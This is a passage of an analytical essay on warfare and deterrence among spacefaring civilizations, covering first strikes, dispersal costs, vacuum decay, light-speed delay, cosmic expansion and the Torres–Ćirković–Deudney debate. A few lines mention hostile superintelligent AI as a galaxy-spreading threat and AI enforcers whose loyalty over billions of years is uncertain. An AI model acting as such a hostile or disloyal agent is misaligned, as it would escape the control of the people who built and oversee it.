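A satellite in orbit cannot dodge a laser and has only a minute or two to avoid a nearby missile. Goodman applies the rule from land warfare that better mobility helps attackers, because a defender can dig in and hold its position. Farther out, the rule partly reverses, because a habitat in open space has nothing to dig into and its best protection is to move away before the weapon arrives.

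Even today, fighting by maneuver in orbit would require vehicles that can move freely and a way to refuel them, according to a workshop report from CGSR (2025), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The center noted that the US Space Force is currently buying something different.

### The case for striking first

In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that space makes preemptive attack almost certain. Nuclear missiles on submarines made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War because they could hit many places at once, each hit was devastating, nothing could stop them, and the victim might not see them in time to retaliate. Gwern thinks space weapons meet all four conditions even better.

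Gwern describes a weapon made from an asteroid or small moon, launched from another star system and fitted with motors to correct its course. In his example, a billion tons of ice approaching at half the speed of light would carry about 3 trillion megatons of energy, equal to the Sun's output over 36 seconds. Blowing it up near its target would achieve nothing, because a billion tons of fragments would still arrive. Vaporizing it far from the target would work, as it would against smaller projectiles, but the defender would have to find it first, and the attacker could make it harder to detect by blackening it with soot.

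An attacker could also sneak into the victim's Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and push one of them inward. Gwern cites an estimate that 70,000 of these bodies are more than 100 kilometers wide. A body falling from 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 46 years to arrive, and an engine that sped it up would be easier to spot. A defender that tracked all the large bodies would have decades to respond, but it would have to keep tracking them forever.

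Gwern's most original point is that the victim of an attack in space may not know whom to blame. Nuclear deterrence works partly because attackers can't hide who they are. Satellites track missiles, and the isotopes in fallout identify the country that made the bomb. But if a rock from your own Kuiper Belt destroys your planet, your surviving forces can't tell from the rock who sent it. A third party might even steal a rock from one system and throw it at another to start a war between them. Gwern suggests that a potential victim could keep a fleet in deep space that attacks automatically when signals from home stop, but the fleet would still have to identify the attacker. This is a serious problem when there are many suspects, but with only one hostile neighbor in range, the victim would usually guess right.

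Gwern also gives the best counterargument. Telescopes can detect engines from very far away, and a planet can hold bigger lasers, thicker armor and oceans to absorb heat. But an asteroid could also carry lasers and armor, and it only has to survive until impact, whereas the defender has to stop it completely. Gwern says it isn't clear who would win, but assumes the worst case.

When Wiblin put this argument to Sandberg, Sandberg replied that the asteroid has to hit something that matters, and a habitat that has moved 100 meters might escape entirely. This weakens Gwern's second condition, because one hit can't destroy a power spread over a million habitats. Moving helps less against a projectile that can steer, and Sandberg says he hasn't worked out what the ultimate missile would be. He worries more about weapons that use information instead of energy. An attacker that knows exactly what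 its target believes can convert it with a letter, instead of blowing up the whole neighborhood because it knows only roughly where the target is. Computer viruses and very persuasive ideas might therefore be the most dangerous weapons.

I think the strongest version of Gwern's case doesn't need asteroids.

If two neighboring powers both depend on Dyson swarms, whichever fires first can use lasers alone to destroy the other's main source of energy in under an hour, without warning. If striking first raised a side's chance of winning from 10% to 90%, then by Fearon's rule for first-strike advantages, no peaceful division would satisfy both sides unless war destroyed more than 80% of what they were fighting over. Hidden lasers with their own fuel would reduce the temptation to strike first, but each side would have to maintain them for as long as it had neighbors.

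### The price of being hard to hit

The structures that make the best use of energy are also the easiest to hit. A Dyson swarm has to stay near its star, and a computing center works fastest when its parts are close together. An owner who wants these structures dispersed when a laser attack comes has to keep them dispersed all the time, so it loses energy and computing speed even if nobody ever attacks.

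To estimate that cost, one would need to know how much energy is lost by living away from stars, how much it takes to keep changing course, and how much useful work depends on machines being close together. A simple formula for the share of output that remains is

e × (1 − p) × (1 − qt)

where e is the share of energy still available after dispersal, p is the share of that energy spent on changing course, q is the share of work that needs closely packed machines, and t is the share of that work's value lost when they are spread out.

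Only p follows from fairly simple physics. A habitat hiding from a star 5 light years away might change its speed by 1 kilometer per second every decade. One hiding only from Andromeda could manage with 100 meters per second every 5 million years, which is 5 million times less per year. With exhaust leaving at 30 kilometers per second, about what today's ion engines achieve, each change of 1 kilometer per second takes about 15 million joules per kilogram. If the habitat uses 1 watt per kilogram in total, that is about 5% of its energy. The habitat would also use up its own mass in propellant every 300 years, so over long periods habitats would need to recycle propellant, for example by throwing loads to one another and catching them.

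The other numbers are guesses. Sunlight at Neptune's distance is 900 times weaker than at Earth's, so distant habitats would probably need fuel or beamed power. Suppose that supplying it wastes 10% of the energy. Light crosses a 1,000-kilometer computing center in 3 milliseconds but takes 3 seconds to travel a million kilometers between habitats, so a calculation that waits for a message at every step would run a thousand times slower across habitats. Most work might fit inside one habitat, but suppose 10% doesn't and loses half its value. The remaining share is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%.

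A 19% loss throughout the cosmic endowment would equal the resources of 3.8 billion galaxies. The loss depends mostly on e. If supplying energy away from stars wasted half of that energy, the total loss would be 55%.

A spacefaring power might lose less by dispersing only what it can't replace. It could keep minds and records in scattered habitats and leave the collectors near the star as expendable equipment. If rebuilding a swarm takes 31 years and little is lost besides the output during that time, a dense swarm produces more on average than a dispersed one as long as attacks come less often than about once every 130 years. But the power would lose most of its energy supply just when a war began.

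### Weapons that spread by themselves

Dispersal protects better against weapons that have to be aimed than against anything that multiplies or spreads after release. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that such threats make a large civilization more fragile than a small one. Stone's examples include self-replicating machines that hunt down civilizations, hostile superintelligent AI, vacuum decay, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact.

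The argument is that if every independent star system has some small, constant chance of releasing one of these, then with enough systems and enough time, somebody almost certainly will. The argument hardly depends on the motive, though Stone thinks the most likely one is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

Ord replied with a simple model. Each settled planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so with n planets the risk of losing everything in a century is roughly

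0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000

The first term falls as planets are added, while the second rises. Total risk is lowest with about six planets, at 7 in a million. (The formula is an approximation for small risks; with a million planets, the exact figure is about 63%.) A galaxy with 100 billion settled systems could keep the risk to 1% per century only if each system's chance of destroying everyone were below one in 10 trillion. Ord made up the inputs, but the total risk also falls and then rises with many others.

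One weakness of Stone's list, raised in the replies, is that a prepared civilization might stop the threats that are most likely to be possible. Stone is certain that self-replicating machines are possible and gives them a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilization. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, doubts that they could, because an advanced civilization could watch for hostile replicators and destroy them early. The danger would come from unwatched places, where a machine that copied itself every 500 years, and whose copies did the same, would have a trillion descendants after 20,000 years if it had enough material. Finnveden thinks there is a less than 50% chance that attack has the overall advantage in space, partly because targets can move unpredictably.

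Vacuum decay is the reverse case, because nobody knows of a defense against it but it may be impossible to cause. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the present state of the universe to a boulder resting in a valley, possibly with a deeper valley beyond the next hill. If there is a deeper valley, physicists call the present state metastable. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 105 physicists and received 20 answers. On average, respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay.

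The 20 answers behind the second average were sharply split. Eleven were 0%, in some cases because nature would already have triggered vacuum decay during the universe's long and violent history. Five were 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone found this argument convincing, but Finnveden objected that physics also allows a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which nobody could build because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. *Destroying the universe* gives a higher probability, about 90%, that the vacuum is metastable, but only about a 25% chance that an advanced civilization could trigger decay on purpose.

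Even a modest chance that such a weapon is possible would matter for conflict. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about the survey, suggests that a power might develop one for defense or to threaten others into submission. A tiny power that could destroy everything might be safe from the largest empire without a fleet, so its defense would be very cheap. But the same threat would also work for extortion, and it would not deter anyone who thought an empty universe better than the present one. The power's neighbors would have reason to inspect every laboratory within reach, or to attack before the weapon was ready.

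Several replies to Stone propose ways to prevent this. One commenter, Buck, expects AI monitors to travel with settlers and enforce the law. Ord suggests that most settlements could do without the ability to cause such disasters, for example because their inhabitants live in virtual worlds and can't affect anything outside. Stone would ban interstellar travel until the problem is solved, but later explained that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%. If monitoring used 1% of every system's output, it would consume 200 million galaxies' worth of resources across the cosmic endowment, whether or not these weapons turned out to be possible.

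## Light-speed delay and cosmic expansion as limits on war

No weapon, ship or message can travel faster than light, and the expansion of space will eventually carry most galaxies so far away that even light cannot reach them. The light-speed delay is settled physics, but the long-run future of the expansion is less certain, and ideas about how powers would behave under either limit are theoretical.

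| Journey | Distance | Time for a message and its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars, on average | 225 million km | 25 minutes |
| Earth to the nearest star | 4.2 light years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 light years | 200,000 years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 2.5 million light years | 5 million years |

### Fighting with old news

A government on Earth could direct a war near Mars despite the signal delay. In a war between stars, its commanders would have to act alone, so before they left it would have to give them the authority to open fire or make peace, and it might find that authority hard to withdraw. If a power in the Milky Way launched projectiles at Andromeda at 90% of light speed, it would have 278,000 years to send an order calling them off, because a later order would arrive after the projectiles did. The defenders would have the same amount of warning, which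 is far too little time for a surrender to reach the Milky Way. They could surrender in time only if the attacker had programmed the projectiles to accept it.

Delay also makes it harder to confirm who attacked. The victim of a laser can see where the beam came from, because light from the lasers' surroundings arrives at the same time. But it can't see who controls the lasers now. If a rogue faction fired them, its neighbors may have overthrown it two million years ago. Asking and getting a reply would take 5 million years, and the reply could be a lie.

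If one of the two galaxies attacked the other, retaliation would arrive at least 5 million years after the first shot and hit whoever lived in the attacker's galaxy by then. Deterrence therefore depends on how much the attacker cares about the distant future. Suppose it discounts the future at one part in a million per year and collects its gains when its weapons strike. Punishment comes 2.5 million years after that, so the attacker gives it only 8% of the weight of an equal loss at the time of the gain. If the two sides were 5 light years apart, the same attacker would hardly discount the punishment at all.

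In negotiations, each side has to work from old estimates of the other's strength. Delay also gives power more time to shift before the two sides can adjust their deal. In Powell's model of preventive war, a shift of about 11 points in the odds is enough to make very patient powers fight if war would destroy 10% of everything. Between neighboring stars, that would take a sudden breakthrough. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, where a single exchange takes 5 million years, a shift of little more than 2 points per million years might be enough. (This is a rough use of the model, since an attack would also take millions of years to arrive.)

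Light-speed delay could also lead a single civilization to make conflicting promises. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that one side of an intergalactic civilization might make a deal with aliens that the other side would not hear about for a billion years. By then, the other side might have promised the same galaxies to somebody else.

### The event horizon

Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the gaps between groups are growing because space is expanding. Ord compares a group to two masses on a stretching rubber sheet, joined by a spring that keeps them the same distance apart. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion is accelerating, and the gaps will eventually double every 12 billion years.

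A beam of light that leaves Earth today will travel forever, but it will take longer and longer to get from one galaxy to the next. It will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away, which is the boundary of the cosmic endowment. Cosmologists call this limit the *event horizon*. Ord calls the region inside it, which contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, the affectable universe. We can see galaxies beyond the horizon only by light they emitted long ago. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of distant space, are now beyond the horizon.

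The horizon closes in by about one light year per year, which puts roughly three galaxies out of reach annually, a tiny fraction of the total. A civilization that waited 100 million years to set out would lose about 2% of what it could have reached, and one that waited 10 billion years would lose about 80%.

The horizon also limits retaliation. Earth can receive replies to its signals only from within 8.2 billion light years. If a power on Earth fired a laser today at a galaxy 10 billion light years away, the beam would eventually arrive, but nothing the victims sent in return could reach Earth. They could retaliate only against the attacker's settlements that were closer to them. Threatening an attacker's homeland therefore cannot work as a deterrent beyond this range.

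Even galaxies that stay in contact for a long time can exchange only a limited number of messages. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many one-way messages a new colony and its home galaxy could ever exchange. The formula is

n = D/r − 1/v

where D is the distance to the event horizon, r is the distance to the colony, and v is the speed of settlement as a fraction of light speed. The nearest large galaxy outside our Local Group, the group of galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way, is about 6 million light years away. A colony there could exchange about 2,770 messages with home. One in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70. The first messages to the nearer colony would take 6 million years each, and the last few would take billions.

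With so little contact, founders would struggle to keep their colonies loyal. Ord notes that a civilization's values might drift so far that we would be tempted to say a different civilization had replaced it. Colonies whose values drifted would not necessarily become hostile, but their founders couldn't count on their help in a war.

If settlement spread at half the speed of light, colonies in about 70% of the final territory could never send a message home. Olson uses this result to qualify the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet might still gather distant resources to fortify it. Colonies that can never signal home can't strengthen its defenses, so such an AI would have no reason to settle that far away.

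### When groups of galaxies lose touch

Eventually each group of galaxies will be alone within its event horizon. Ord puts this about 150 billion years from now, and *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* puts it at about 118 billion. After that, no fleet, laser beam, message or even vacuum decay will be able to pass between groups, so they will no longer need to defend themselves against one another. Slower weapons will lose their reach sooner. By Ord's figures, ships that travel at 2% of light speed could no longer leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

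Deterrence could weaken as isolation approaches. For two groups now 6 million light years apart, there is a period of about 12 billion years just before isolation when an attack could still arrive but retaliation could not. In game theory, a known last round can undermine cooperation in earlier rounds too. But the groups would be more than 8 billion light years apart by then, and light sent between them would lose most of its energy as space stretched. An attack that late might not be worth the effort even if nobody could punish it.

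Cosmic expansion isolates galaxy groups from one another, but it doesn't separate rivals within a group. The Local Group's 55 galaxies will all have merged by about 450 billion years from now, and powers that share the group will remain neighbors for as long as they exist. Large clusters would hold more potential rivals. The Virgo cluster, for example, has about 1,000 galaxies. Nagamine and Loeb's *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* finds that bound structures stop changing within about 30 billion years. Powers would therefore know their permanent neighbors long before they lost touch with everyone else.

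Usable energy will last much longer than contact between clusters. The smallest stars burn for tens of trillions of years, roughly a hundred times longer than it takes for clusters to become isolated. A civilization could then feed matter to black holes and capture the energy released as it falls in. Sandberg thinks this could continue until protons decay, if they do, more than 10³⁶ years from now. But energy won't last forever, and *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that every civilization in a universe like ours has a finite lifetime.

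The share of a group's energy that goes to defense against other groups therefore depends on how much energy it uses before isolation. Suppose a group spreads its energy use evenly over 15 trillion years and devotes 10% of its output to this defense for the first 150 billion years, before it is isolated. This takes only 0.1% of its total energy. If the group had to use half its energy before isolation, the share would be 5%. Defense against rivals within the group remains necessary after isolation, so devoting 10% of output to it would take 10% of the total.

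Storing energy is plausible because most of the available energy is in matter that stars won't burn. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. But a large store would be a tempting target, and a civilization that saved its fuel for after isolation would have to protect it from other groups for the 150 billion years until then.

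### If dark energy fades

These dates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, but recent observations have raised doubts about that. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, describes a large catalog of exploding stars that points to a change. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, finds that combined data from galaxies, supernovae and the early universe favor a recent fall in dark energy's density. Most of the evidence for a change disappeared when Gialamas and colleagues removed 194 nearby supernovae from an earlier analysis, but newer galaxy data favor a change even without any supernovae.

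The effect on war would depend on how far dark energy weakens. If the expansion keeps accelerating, even at a lower rate, Ord expects roughly similar limits. If the acceleration stops for good, there may be no limit on how many galaxies a civilization can reach, and groups might never become isolated enough to stop needing defenses against each other. One model that Gialamas fits gives a 93.8% chance that the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse, which would bring distant rivals closer together. But that figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and the single best fit has no collapse. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls a collapse a remote possibility. For now the expansion is still accelerating, according to *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026).

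### Guarding only the border

A large territory may be cheaper to defend, per galaxy, than a small one. In a spherical territory of radius R, the share of the volume that lies within a depth d of the edge is

1 − (1 − d/R)³

For a territory with a radius of 1 billion light years and a border zone 10 million light years deep, the share is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The table shows how the share changes with the size of the territory. The last column assumes that galaxies in the border zone spend 20% of their output on defense and other galaxies spend nothing.

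| Radius of the territory | Share within 10 million light years of the edge | Average spending on defense |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million light years | 88% | 17.5% |
| 100 million light years | 27% | 5.4% |
| 1 billion light years | 3% | 0.6% |
| 5 billion light years | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The interior can go undefended only if it contains no rivals and attackers cannot strike deep inside it. A territory divided among a thousand powers that distrust each other has a thousand borders, and one whose colonies may rebel has a potential enemy in every galaxy. Distance protects well against lasers. To hit a Dyson swarm a billion light years away, an attacker would have to predict where its star would be after 2 billion years. A star like the Sun circles its galaxy about nine times in that period.

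The interior can rely on early warning instead of a standing army against an invasion that the border zone detects. If ships traveling at 90% of light speed broke through the border, a light-speed warning would reach a galaxy 100 million light years behind it 11 million years before the ships did. If a Dyson swarm takes only 31 years to build, the interior would have plenty of time to arm.

Small self-replicating probes are the main difficulty because no border could stop them all. Every galaxy would need at least enough sensors and weapons to find and destroy those that got through. If that took 1% of output everywhere, a territory with a radius of 1 billion light years would spend an average of about 1.6% of its output on defense, mostly in the interior.

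The border galaxies would also have to fight with the forces already there. Reinforcements from the center of this territory would take at least a billion years to arrive, so the larger power could not use its full strength against a smaller neighbor unless it had moved forces to the border long before.

### How far away the neighbors might be

If no aliens are within reach, the only borders will be between powers that came from Earth. An alien civilization that sets out now from more than about 33 billion light years away could never reach any galaxy that we could reach.

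The best-known estimate of the distance to other civilizations comes from the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). Grabby civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilizations like ours from arising there. In the model, evolution has to pass through several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a technological species. With n such steps, the chance of success by time t rises as t^n. Most civilizations should then appear far in the future, around stars that live much longer than the Sun, so it is puzzling that humans exist so early. The proposed explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a species like ours can only arise before they do.

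Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. They argue that we don't see any because these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, so in most places where we could see one, it would already have reached us. The model leaves open whether civilizations that meet would fight or keep a peaceful border.

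In the model, each civilization ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, a sphere with that many galaxies would have a radius of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. Between 2% and 13% of its volume would lie within 10 million light years of the edge. The civilization's borders would form within a few billion years and last until isolation, more than 100 billion years later.

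The main objection is that there may be no hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that complex life could not evolve until Earth's environment could support it. Each evolutionary step could then have been likely once conditions allowed it, and humans would have appeared when they did because the planet had only recently become suitable. The paper doesn't claim to disprove the hard-steps model, but if its proposal is right, humanity's early arrival is weaker evidence for grabby aliens, and the estimated distances lose much of their support.

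Expanding civilizations might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty sky would then be much weaker evidence about whether anyone is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the signs are subtle, we can't infer from current observations how fast these civilizations expand.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a simpler model without hard steps. Civilizations or machines start spreading at random, at a constant rate, and no observers like us can arise in the regions they take over. In this model, they can be extremely rare and still fill much of the universe. If they spread at a tenth of light speed, half the universe is already full even if only one galaxy in a million has ever produced them. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough.

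We can't learn the true rate from the model. Kipping shows that if we should favor theories on which more observers like us exist, the most likely universe is about 63% full. But philosophers disagree about that principle, and under a rival one our existence is almost no evidence of how full the universe is.

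## Whether spreading through space makes hostility permanent

Even if no aliens are within reach, powers that began on Earth could become one another's enemies. In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued that this would be extremely hard to avoid. Torres made the case in the journal *Futures* and, for general readers, in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). The argument is theoretical and draws on evolutionary biology and the study of international relations:

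1. Colonies will diverge into different species with different cultures and values.
2. Beings so different and so far apart won't trust each other, so they will arm.
3. No government can keep the peace between them, because none can act in time across light years.
4. Deterrence will fail too, because there will be too many suspects and too many powerful weapons.
5. A civilization that spreads will therefore live in constant fear, and humanity should put off leaving for as long as it can.

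The philosopher John Danaher gives a shorter version of the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). In this version, peace requires a Leviathan, Hobbes's term for an authority strong enough to make everyone keep the rules. Nobody can build one across such distances, so settlers can't rule out a catastrophic war. Danaher notes that this shows only that war is possible, while Torres sometimes seems to mean that it is likely. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects nearly every step of the argument.

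### Whether difference is a reason to attack

Torres expects natural selection and deliberate changes to bodies and brains to produce new species, while isolated populations develop their own languages, religions and governments. Some populations may come to doubt that others are conscious, and would then feel no more guilt about harming them than people feel about kicking a stone.

Machines could avoid some of this divergence by copying themselves very accurately. If errors occur once in a billion copies, only one in a million probes would differ from the original after 1,000 generations. But accurate copying wouldn't stop a colony from changing its mind or deliberately rewriting itself.

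Ćirković replies that aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward kin are products of natural selection, which will stop shaping minds that can copy and redesign themselves. He thinks anyone who expects other causes of war to dominate must show that they will. But later in the same paper he argues that an AI built to make spaceships would defeat one built to make paperclips and fill the universe with its own values, which amounts to natural selection favoring machines that expand.

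Different values do not in themselves give powers a reason to attack each other. If one power wants bright stars for fast computing and another wants dim stars that burn for trillions of years, they have less to fight over than two identical powers that each want the same stars for themselves. Divergence does more harm by eroding goodwill. In the earlier contest-model example with a tenth of output exposed, two powers with goodwill toward each other spend 2.5% of their resources on arms. That rises to 5% if they become indifferent to each other, and even if they become hostile, it rises only to 7.5%.

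Values about what other people do in their own territory are more dangerous. One scenario that Danaher takes from Torres is a colony that adopts an extreme form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is what matters, and sets out to kill everything that can suffer. Such a colony would have a reason to attack its neighbors even if they owned nothing it wanted.

Ćirković thinks movements like this would send messages instead of fleets, much as religions today rely more on television preachers than on crusades. He also expects defenses against dangerous ideas to improve by many orders of magnitude. The second prediction weakens the first, because a movement that can't persuade its neighbors has only bribery and force left.

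His better objection is that people would diverge on Earth too. Genetic engineering, machine implants and new ideologies don't require space travel, and enemies on one planet can reach each other far more easily than enemies in different star systems. Torres could answer that a government on Earth might at least keep order among diverging groups. The case against leaving would then depend less on divergence than on whether anyone can keep order in space.

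### Distrust when defense is cheap

Torres relies on the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself look to the other like preparations for attack. If you distrust your neighbor and start carrying a knife, she may see it and buy a gun, even though neither of you wants a fight. Ćirković's point about aggressive instincts doesn't answer this argument, since peaceful and perfectly rational neighbors can also end up arming against each other.

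What does help is cheap defense. If the offense-defense balance is 100:1 in the defender's favor, safety from an equal neighbor takes only 1% of a power's resources, so it hardly needs to know what the neighbor intends. At 2:1, safety takes half of everything it owns, and a mistake about the neighbor's intentions is very expensive. (Both figures assume that the defender doesn't have to guard many places at once.)

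Torres imagines billions of species, and defending against a large coalition of them could cost far more. But its members would have to trust each other enough to send their forces away and leave their homes exposed. If distrust is as deep as Torres expects, joint attacks should be rare.

Danaher doubts that distance produces a Hobbesian trap. In Hobbes's account, people fight over scarce goods, out of fear, and for reputation. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little cause to fight for any of these reasons. Danaher asks why he should care what neighbors 200 light years away are doing.

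Distance removes many reasons to attack, but a distant power with large enough laser arrays could still destroy Earth and kill an owner living there. Because he might lose everything, he would have to consider that possibility, however little contact there had been.

Scarcity could also return once the galaxy is full. Ships that average half the speed of light can cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, and the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so powers would spend nearly all of their history with no empty stars nearby. Ćirković points out that even if settlers had claimed 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended, and attacking an owner instead of taking one of those would be foolish. This is a good argument, but only while the galaxy is filling up. He suggests that powers could then go to other galaxies, but those will fill up too.

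### Whether any government can police across light years

A police force is of little use if it takes three weeks to respond to a robbery. Torres argues that a galactic government would be far slower, because its officers might need decades to reach even a nearby star.

*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government needs to get a message to its farthest territory within about three months and an army there within about six. Gottlieb takes this to mean that a government could rule everything within about six light-months. That is too generous, because a message would take six months to travel that far, twice as long as Kohler allows, and an army would have to move at the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed, an army could cover only 0.05 light years in six months. That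 is about 3,200 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, far enough to reach every planet in the solar system, but the nearest star is 84 times as far away.

Ćirković complains that Torres treats Mars and Andromeda as the same problem. He considers delays of minutes or hours trivial, and thinks delays of years or decades would be like those of ancient empires, especially for people with very long lives. In his view, only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. He is right about the solar system, but the empires Kohler discusses coped with delays of months, not decades. Longer lives would make waiting easier, since a ten-year delay is the same share of a 1,600-year life as a six-month delay is of an 80-year one. But they wouldn't make help arrive sooner, and a laser can destroy a Dyson swarm in under an hour.

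All of this assumes enforcement has to come from the center. Forethought agrees that distance makes it much harder to punish aggressors after the fact, but proposes sending AI enforcers on every probe so that they arrive with the settlers. If those enforcers stayed loyal to a common law, light-speed delay would no longer prevent policing. The difficulty would be keeping them loyal for billions of years, which is a problem of design and politics.

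### Is anarchy the same as war?

Without such an authority, colonies would resemble states on Earth, which already live without a world government. Danaher mentions two theories of how these states keep the peace: democracies tend not to fight each other, and neither do countries that trade. Torres replies that nothing guarantees that colonies will be democracies or trading partners. This is true, but as Fearon's argument about bargaining implies, the absence of these two reasons for peace is not itself a reason for war.

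Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "war". Hobbes counted as war any period in which people were known to be ready to fight, even if nobody did. Torres uses the word in the same sense in predicting that civilizations will "wallow in perpetual anxiety" between confrontations. By that standard, two powers that watch each other for a billion years without fighting are at war the whole time. The states of 2025, which spent 2.5% of world output on their militaries, would also count as being at war.

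### Too many suspects

Torres thinks deterrence would fail because the victim of an attack might have thousands of possible enemies and no way to tell which one was responsible. If the victim retaliates at random against one of 20 equally likely suspects, the attacker faces only a 5% chance of punishment, and the victim will probably start a second war with an innocent power.

But a power can also deter attackers it can't identify by making an attack unlikely to succeed. The number of suspects matters most when defense is weak. How much it matters also depends on the weapon, since a laser beam can be traced to its source, while a rock that has changed course several times may not be traceable.

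Ćirković finds Torres least reasonable on weapons. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least tens of millions of years and as much energy as is contained in the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. That rules out one kind of galaxy-destroying weapon, but Torres's argument doesn't depend on it, because lasers that can burn a neighbor's swarm are frightening enough. Torres adds that defenses have often lagged behind new weapons, and that a short gap could be fatal. This is a serious worry while powers are still inventing things, though it should fade if technology stops advancing.

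The last step toward war is preemption. Torres argues that even a power without malice may strike first because it fears that a neighbor will attack someday. A simple calculation suggests that this fear alone rarely justifies a first strike. Suppose B cares only about survival and thinks there is a 1% chance that A will eventually destroy it. Suppose also that A will certainly destroy B if B strikes first and fails. Striking then makes sense only if it is more than 99% likely to work. If the same total danger comes equally from 100 neighbors, destroying one removes only a hundredth of it, so the strike has to be about 99.99% likely to work. The other 99 would also see the strike, which could make them more likely to attack B.

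Having many neighbors therefore makes each preemptive strike less worthwhile, which is the opposite of what Torres suggests. A strike becomes more worthwhile if B thinks an attack is probable, or if the side that fires first nearly always wins.

### Deudney's nearer danger

Torres's article was partly inspired by *Dark Skies*, a 2020 book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who expects the trouble to start long before anyone reaches another star. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), Deudney describes three ways expansion could bring a harshly hierarchical government to Earth. A state that controlled orbit could fire down on all the others and so rule them in practice. Huge orbital structures built for peaceful purposes, such as supplying energy, could also serve as weapons against any place on Earth, and he thinks somebody would use them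 that way. Finally, once other worlds had large populations, Earth would have to unite and arm itself heavily against them.

The colonies might be no freer. Deudney thinks whoever controls a habitat's air and water controls its people, according to Bleddyn Bowen, who studies space warfare. Bowen finds this danger of tyranny all too plausible and the overall argument logically sound, but thinks Deudney is too pessimistic about extinction.

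Like Torres, Deudney expects that no common government would keep the peace between worlds, and he expects this even within the solar system. But he also fears too much government on each world, because outside threats would push Earth toward tyranny, and control of life support would make tyranny easy in the colonies.

The most detailed rebuttal is *Not so dark skies*, a Space Review article by the space-settlement advocate Al Globus. He objects that Deudney never puts numbers on anything and never compares the dangers of settling space with those of staying home. He also argues that asteroids, which are central to Deudney's account of future wars, make poor weapons. A large asteroid might not pass close enough to a given target for centuries. Steering one into Earth is much harder than making it miss, because Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes. Anyone tracking dangerous asteroids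 would probably notice the change of course, and nuclear warheads are easier to hide and aim.

This weakens the example more than the general point that the machinery of space travel can also be used to destroy things. Roy (2020), in a review also titled *Dark Skies*, exaggerates in saying that a space shuttle moving at a tenth of light speed would be a planet killer. A 100-ton ship at that speed would carry about 11,000 megatons of energy, which is less than a thousandth of the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, but more than that of all today's nuclear weapons combined.

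Globus also doubts that outside threats produce tyranny. Britain and France faced roughly the same dangers as Germany and Italy but stayed democratic. These few cases can't settle the question, but they show that outside threats don't always lead to tyranny.

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, accepts that anarchy between worlds would be dangerous and proposes a federation that colonies would belong to from the start. A message takes about five hours to reach Pluto, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, so distance alone shouldn't prevent a federation from working. He acknowledges that the American federation had a civil war. That war was over slavery, so even a union with short delays can break apart over a difference in values.

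Even a ruinous arms race around the Sun would waste only a tiny fraction of the cosmic endowment, because the Sun is one of roughly 10²² stars. The arms race would matter more if the winner sent its weapons and institutions out with the first interstellar settlers.

### Three conclusions the argument might support

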